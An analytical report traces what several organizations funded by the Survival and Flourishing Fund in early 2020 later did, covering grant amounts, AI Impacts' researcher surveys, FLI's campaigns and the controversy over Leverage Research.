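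Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave it $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz's gift was more than four times everything SFF has recommended for MIRI since the round of early 2020. In the autumn of 2026 MIRI was publishing policy memos, including one in October that collected Chinese statements supporting international cooperation on AI. MIRI had also started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis.

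### QURI

QURI's best-known product is Squiggle, a small programming language in which a user can enter a range instead of a single number. For example, a charity might estimate that a project will need 2 to 8 people, at $10,000 to $40,000 each. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives $20,000 to $320,000. Squiggle instead treats each range as a probability distribution with a 90% chance of containing the true value, draws many random pairs of values and multiplies each pair. This gives a narrower range of about $30,000 to $213,000, because the number of people and the cost of each are unlikely to be at the same extreme together.

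The tool shows a forecaster's uncertainty and lets other people adjust an assumption and see how the result changes. It can't improve the original ranges, so a charity that is far too optimistic about its costs will get a precise-looking distribution around the wrong number.

SFF recommended $461,000 for QURI in early 2022, more than twice the 2020 grant. In 2024 it recommended only $62,000, through the research organization Rethink Priorities, and QURI does not appear in the 2025 or 2026 rounds. QURI may not have applied, or it may have found other donors, so the decline could have little to do with the quality of its software.

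### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours gave career advice on a wide range of global problems in 2020. In 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans), helping people make its development go well. The 2020 grant went through the Centre for Effective Altruism's American charity, which later became part of a group called Effective Ventures. 80,000 Hours left that group in 2025 to become independent.

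The evidence for its influence is stronger than for most of the recipients. In Open Philanthropy's second survey, in 2023, about 350 people chose the influences that had mattered most to them from a long list. 80,000 Hours received the most mentions, about 125. LessWrong received about 40, not counting Yudkowsky's writing, and Lightcone's other work about 15. Habryka divided these numbers by rough budgets and got 6.4 mentions per million dollars for 80,000 Hours and 6.8 for Lightcone. He called the calculation "an abuse of numbers", and the difference is far too small to be meaningful. The caveats about who answered the earlier survey also apply to this one.

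The budget of 80,000 Hours had grown to about $15 million a year by the end of 2025, again by Habryka's estimate. SFF's later recommendations for the organization total $212,000, or about five days' spending at that rate. SFF's support in early 2020 was already a small part of the organization's income, and its later growth probably did not depend on that support.

Recent work by 80,000 Hours overlaps with Lightcone's. The organization uses the hours people spend with its material as a main measure of success, and it reported 578,733 hours in its latest impact report. Habryka points out that a large part came from a video about *AI 2027*. Hours spent watching a video are also a very different outcome from career changes, which were the usual aim of the advice SFF supported in 2020.

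### The Future Society

During the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, The Future Society argued for obligations on the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act came into force in 2024 and contains such obligations. Many other groups also pushed for them, some governments resisted, and the release of ChatGPT during the negotiations changed the politics of the issue. This makes it very difficult to tell what one small organization contributed, let alone what its $160,000 from SFF did.

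Apart from Lightcone, The Future Society has had the steadiest support from SFF. It received awards in late 2020 and in every year from 2022 to 2026. The 2026 award consisted of $42,000 from Tallinn, another $150,000 that appears to be matching money, and $277,000 from Moskovitz. This record is slightly better evidence of good work than most repeat funding, because the recommenders changed from year to year and Moskovitz was new to SFF's rounds. But it shows only that successive panels liked The Future Society's work, and they may have relied on its reputation as much as on its results.

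### FLI

FLI became famous in March 2023, when it published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk. No laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company a few months later. Some AI ethics researchers complained that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from the harm existing systems were doing. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said later that year that he hadn't expected the companies to stop, and that the letter had made it acceptable to talk about the danger.

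In October 2025 FLI followed it with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. This was a much bigger demand than a six-month pause and close to MIRI's position.

FLI could afford such campaigns because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. That is more than 4,000 times the $140,000 grant of early 2020. The grant may have helped FLI at the time, but it has no visible connection with the much richer organization FLI became a year later.

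FLI then began funding grants through the S-process. It contributed $1.55 million to the second round of 2023 and $1 million to a special round in 2024 for chips with built-in controls on their use. Together, these contributions were about five times what SFF had recommended for FLI in the two rounds of 2020. FLI's 2023 recipients included AI Impacts and The Future Society, both of which had also been recipients in the round of early 2020. Almost all of The Future Society's $376,000 in 2023 came from FLI.

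### GCRI

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded GCRI in 2011, and it was still tiny in 2020. Baum wrote several papers that year. One was about the medium-term effects of AI, a topic he hoped could unite people worried about present harms with those worried about distant ones. Another was about plans for deflecting asteroids. Using a nuclear weapon for this would probably break international law, and Baum argued that decisions about planetary defence should account for the risk of war.

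GCRI also ran an advice programme for people who wanted to work on catastrophic risks. GCRI (2020) reported that 60 people from more than 17 countries responded between January and July, and that its staff spoke to 36 of them and made 13 introductions. Some later helped with its AI projects, a few of them for pay, but GCRI said it had too little money to pay everyone who helped. Another donor, Gordon Irlam, paid for the programme, so it doesn't belong among the results of SFF's grant, although it happened in the same months.

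Of the seven, GCRI is the most likely to have depended on SFF in 2020. SFF recommended $349,000 for it across that year's two rounds, more than GCRI spent all year. GCRI ended 2020 with about $600,000 in cash and pledges and planned to spend $400,000 in 2021, so the grants probably helped it expand and gave it some security. The later awards were much smaller: $48,000 in 2021, $15,000 in 2022 and $53,000 in 2024.

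## What the seven smaller recipients went on to do

Only three of the seven smaller recipients got further awards under their own names in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, compared with all seven of the larger ones. The table gives amounts in thousands of dollars and leaves out money that a recipient later received on behalf of other projects.

| Recipient | Early 2020 | All later awards | Latest round with an award |
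|---|---:|---:|---|
| Leverage Research | 80 | – | – |
| AI Impacts | 60 | 1,541 | 351 (2026) |
| Milan Griffes | 30 | – | – |
| BERI/CSER Collaboration | 20 | 37 | 37 (early 2021) |
| Metamorphic Group | 20 | – | – |
| Convergence Analysis | 10 | 218 | 35 (2026) |
| Future of Humanity Foundation | 10 | – | – |

AI Impacts received 86% of the later money. Leverage Research, which received the largest of these grants in 2020, has received nothing since, although SFF's donors helped pay for a history of it.

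### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders founded Leverage in 2011, and for eight years it was more like a community than an institute. Its members largely chose their own research, and many lived together. Much of their work was on psychology and drew on Anders's Connection Theory, according to which people act on their beliefs to achieve a few basic goals. If that is right, changing the beliefs behind a harmful habit should change the habit. Leverage published little. It also ran some of the first effective altruism conferences and, by its own count, grew to 45 collaborators in several organizations.

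This phase ended in mid-2019, several months before SFF called for applications. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism who had just joined Leverage, explained that its teams had developed separate cultures and plans, and that some members didn't want the central management Leverage now seemed to need. Leverage Research (2023) said more bluntly that coordination between the teams had broken down. Most members left. Anders kept the name for a small institute to study "early stage science", or how people make discoveries in fields that don't yet have established methods. He also continued to run Paradigm Academy, a training company that shared managers with the institute.

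The $80,000 went to an institute that had existed in its new form for less than a year. All of it came from Tallinn, who had also funded the institute in its old form. Anyone evaluating the application could have read the account in which Hesketh-Rowe apologized for Leverage's adversarial behaviour towards neighbouring organizations, its poor communication and its treatment of some individuals, but the most serious allegations were not yet public.

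In the autumn of 2021, a pseudonymous post, *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, reported that some former members felt severely harmed, while others thought Leverage had been a deeply worthwhile experiment. The post took no position on whether Leverage had done more good than harm. In October Zoe Curzi, a former member, published a long account of her time there, which LessWrong readers discussed at length under the title *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*. David Z. Morris, in *Crying Through the Walls* (2026), a very hostile article about Leverage, interprets her account as describing cult-like conditioning that led to a series of psychological crises.

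Curzi also wrote that Anders had asked her at least three times to sign an agreement about sharing information, and had told her each time that everyone else had signed. According to a later email to former members, just over half had signed. The email may have gone to people nobody had asked to sign, so the discrepancy doesn't prove that Anders misled her.

Leverage's defenders replied that it was now a different organization, that its four people worked remotely, mostly on the history of science, and that it was doing no new psychological research. In April 2022 Leverage published a report on former members' experiences and a paper about "intention research", one of its stranger lines of work. According to the paper, some of its researchers had tried from 2017 to reproduce effects they had encountered in bodywork and energy healing. They came to believe that people's expectations partly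 determine what they communicate to each other without words.

Leverage Research says the controversy is almost entirely about the years before the reorganization. The accounts of harm do concern those years, so the 2020 grant can't have paid for what they describe. But Anders stayed in charge after the reorganization, and in 2023 one of the institute's three programmes was distributing introspection methods from the earlier period so that outsiders could test them.

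The history programme is the best evidence of how Leverage spent its money after 2019. By January 2023 it had produced five case studies on electricity, including ones on William Gilbert's early experiments, the invention of the Leyden jar (a device for storing electric charge) and Ørsted's discovery of electromagnetism. The staff transcribed and translated three unpublished letters by Kleist, one of the jar's inventors. They expected to need 13 studies for electricity alone, and hoped to go on to astronomy, chemistry and other sciences.

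Leverage hypothesizes that many social sciences have struggled because they imitate the methods of mature sciences, when they should learn from how those sciences began. The case studies may be good history, but they are a weak test of this idea because Leverage chose only fields that succeeded. Researchers in failed fields may have worked in much the same way.

*Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (2024) describes the methods and findings of the old psychology programme. In 2026 Morris described Anders as still presiding over a much smaller Leverage.

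### The article that SFF's donors helped fund

SFF's 2026 round includes $21,000 from Tallinn and $25,000 from Dustin Moskovitz for "The Inside Story of Leverage Research 1.0", an article of about 14,000 words that the journalist Lydia Laurenson published on Substack on 1 July 2026. The receiving charity is Independent Arts & Media, which sponsors arts and media projects.

Laurenson had originally sold the article to *New York Magazine*, which would have paid her $9,500. She withdrew it early that year because, as she explains in *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'* (2026), she felt that any version the magazine would print would be subtly hostile to Leverage. She then needed money for fact-checkers, and expected fact-checking and other costs to come to $15,000 at most. Someone connected with SFF's speculation grants encouraged her to ask for more than she needed,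 and she received $35,000. The amounts on SFF's list add up to $46,000, and neither she nor SFF explains the difference.

Morris's article quotes passages about the old Leverage in which a recruit hears screaming and crying through the walls and colleagues assure him that this is a normal result of the psychology programme. Another member had headaches and crippling anxiety after bodywork experiments. Members came to call it an "emergency" when someone was, for example, screaming or convulsing and needed hours of help. The former recruit still has panic attacks so severe that he can't drive, and he and the other member both feel that their colleagues abandoned them.

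Morris calls the article "paid propaganda" because Tallinn had funded Leverage and SFF money then paid for its history. Laurenson replies that, as far as she knows, she has never had any contact with Tallinn, and that she was told he neither oversees nor administers the speculation grants. She also discloses that one of her main sources is a close friend and that she socializes with many former members. She says she refused large offers of money from some of them and let nobody in the story see it before publication.

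Her reply makes it less likely that Tallinn influenced the article, but the conflict of interest remains because he was paying for an account of an organization he had supported. That is a reason for more caution about the article's framing and omissions than about the injuries it reports, since a sympathetic funder would be unlikely to want those publicized.

Oliver Habryka's criticism is more useful on this point because he had been an intern at Leverage and belongs to the circle that SFF funds. He thought almost everything in the article was literally true, but called it mediocre and said it emphasized the wrong things. In his view, it left out many lies by Leverage staff and Leverage's attempt to take over the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it was too dismissive of Curzi. Leverage's own earlier account was milder, with Hesketh-Rowe conceding that it had acted unilaterally and should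 have tried harder to talk to other organizations. Habryka also said that several people had clearly had psychotic breaks at Leverage. Laurenson says she restored warnings about such breaks, cut from earlier drafts, so that readers would not treat the article as instructions.

### AI Impacts

AI Impacts is best known for asking machine-learning researchers when they expect AI to outperform people. It surveyed 352 researchers in 2016 and 738 in 2022. Its largest survey, in autumn 2023, received responses from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted.

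Researchers in the survey estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continued without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, which had put it at 2060. These figures record what researchers thought in 2023 and are not a current forecast.

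Even at the time, the answers depended heavily on the wording. The survey's date for a 50% chance of machines being able to do all occupations was 2116, 69 years later than its date for all tasks. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the published machine learning researchers who answered were evidently not consistent forecasters.

Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of the survey's respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About 68% still thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer, but the sample was large enough that such worries are hard to dismiss as the opinion of a few outsiders.

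The 2020 grant probably had little to do with the 2023 survey, because SFF had by then recommended much larger sums for AI Impacts: $303,000 in early 2021 and $546,000 in late 2022. It recommended another $341,000 in late 2023. AI Impacts got nothing in 2024 or 2025, for reasons not given in the list. In 2026 it got $112,000 from Tallinn and $239,000 from Moskovitz, with MIRI still its receiving charity.

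### The institutes at Cambridge and Oxford

The $20,000 for the BERI/CSER Collaboration is hard to connect with any particular piece of research. In early 2021 Tallinn gave another $37,000 to the collaboration and $145,000 to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk itself. SFF's 2024 round included $280,000 for AI: Futures and Responsibility, a Cambridge programme that the centre helps to run.

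The arrangement became much more common, though the results of the early 2020 collaboration may not have been the reason. Since early 2020 SFF has recommended about $3.2 million for BERI's named collaborations with university groups, including ones at Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford. The Cambridge centre's share of this was just over 1%. BERI has also begun hosting other projects, and it was the receiving charity for several of them in 2026.

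The Future of Humanity Foundation was meant to do something similar for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford. Outside help would have been useful in 2020, when the Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI was part of, stopped it from raising funds and hiring.

SFF recommended no further money for the foundation after McCaleb's $10,000. Over the next two rounds, it recommended about $1 million for FHI's work through other charities: $248,000 through Oxford for FHI's Research Scholars Programme, $495,000 for a collaboration with BERI, and $270,000 through BERI for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of FHI. Donors who wanted to help FHI from outside the university could already do so through BERI.

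In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The university made this decision, so the closure is not evidence that the foundation did its job badly. Some of the work continued elsewhere with SFF's support. SFF awarded the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had become independent, $552,000 in 2026, plus a possible $274,000 in matching money. Bostrom's new organization, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, was to receive $170,000 in 2024 and $60,000 in 2025.

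### Convergence Analysis, Metamorphic Group and Milan Griffes

Convergence Analysis has been more important to SFF as a host for other projects than as a recipient. Its own later awards total $218,000, most of it for AI Clarity, a project on how the development of AI might unfold. Over the same period, SFF recommended $702,000 for other projects that used Convergence as their receiving charity. Of this, $414,000 was for Modeling Cooperation, a research project that SFF had already supported in 2019 and that Convergence still hosted in 2026.

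There is no obvious public record of what Metamorphic Group did with its $20,000.

Griffes's degree subject, mental health, was close to his public writing. In 2019 he had offered prizes on the EA Forum for the best arguments against treating psychedelics as a priority for effective altruists. SFF's list does not show whether he completed the degree.
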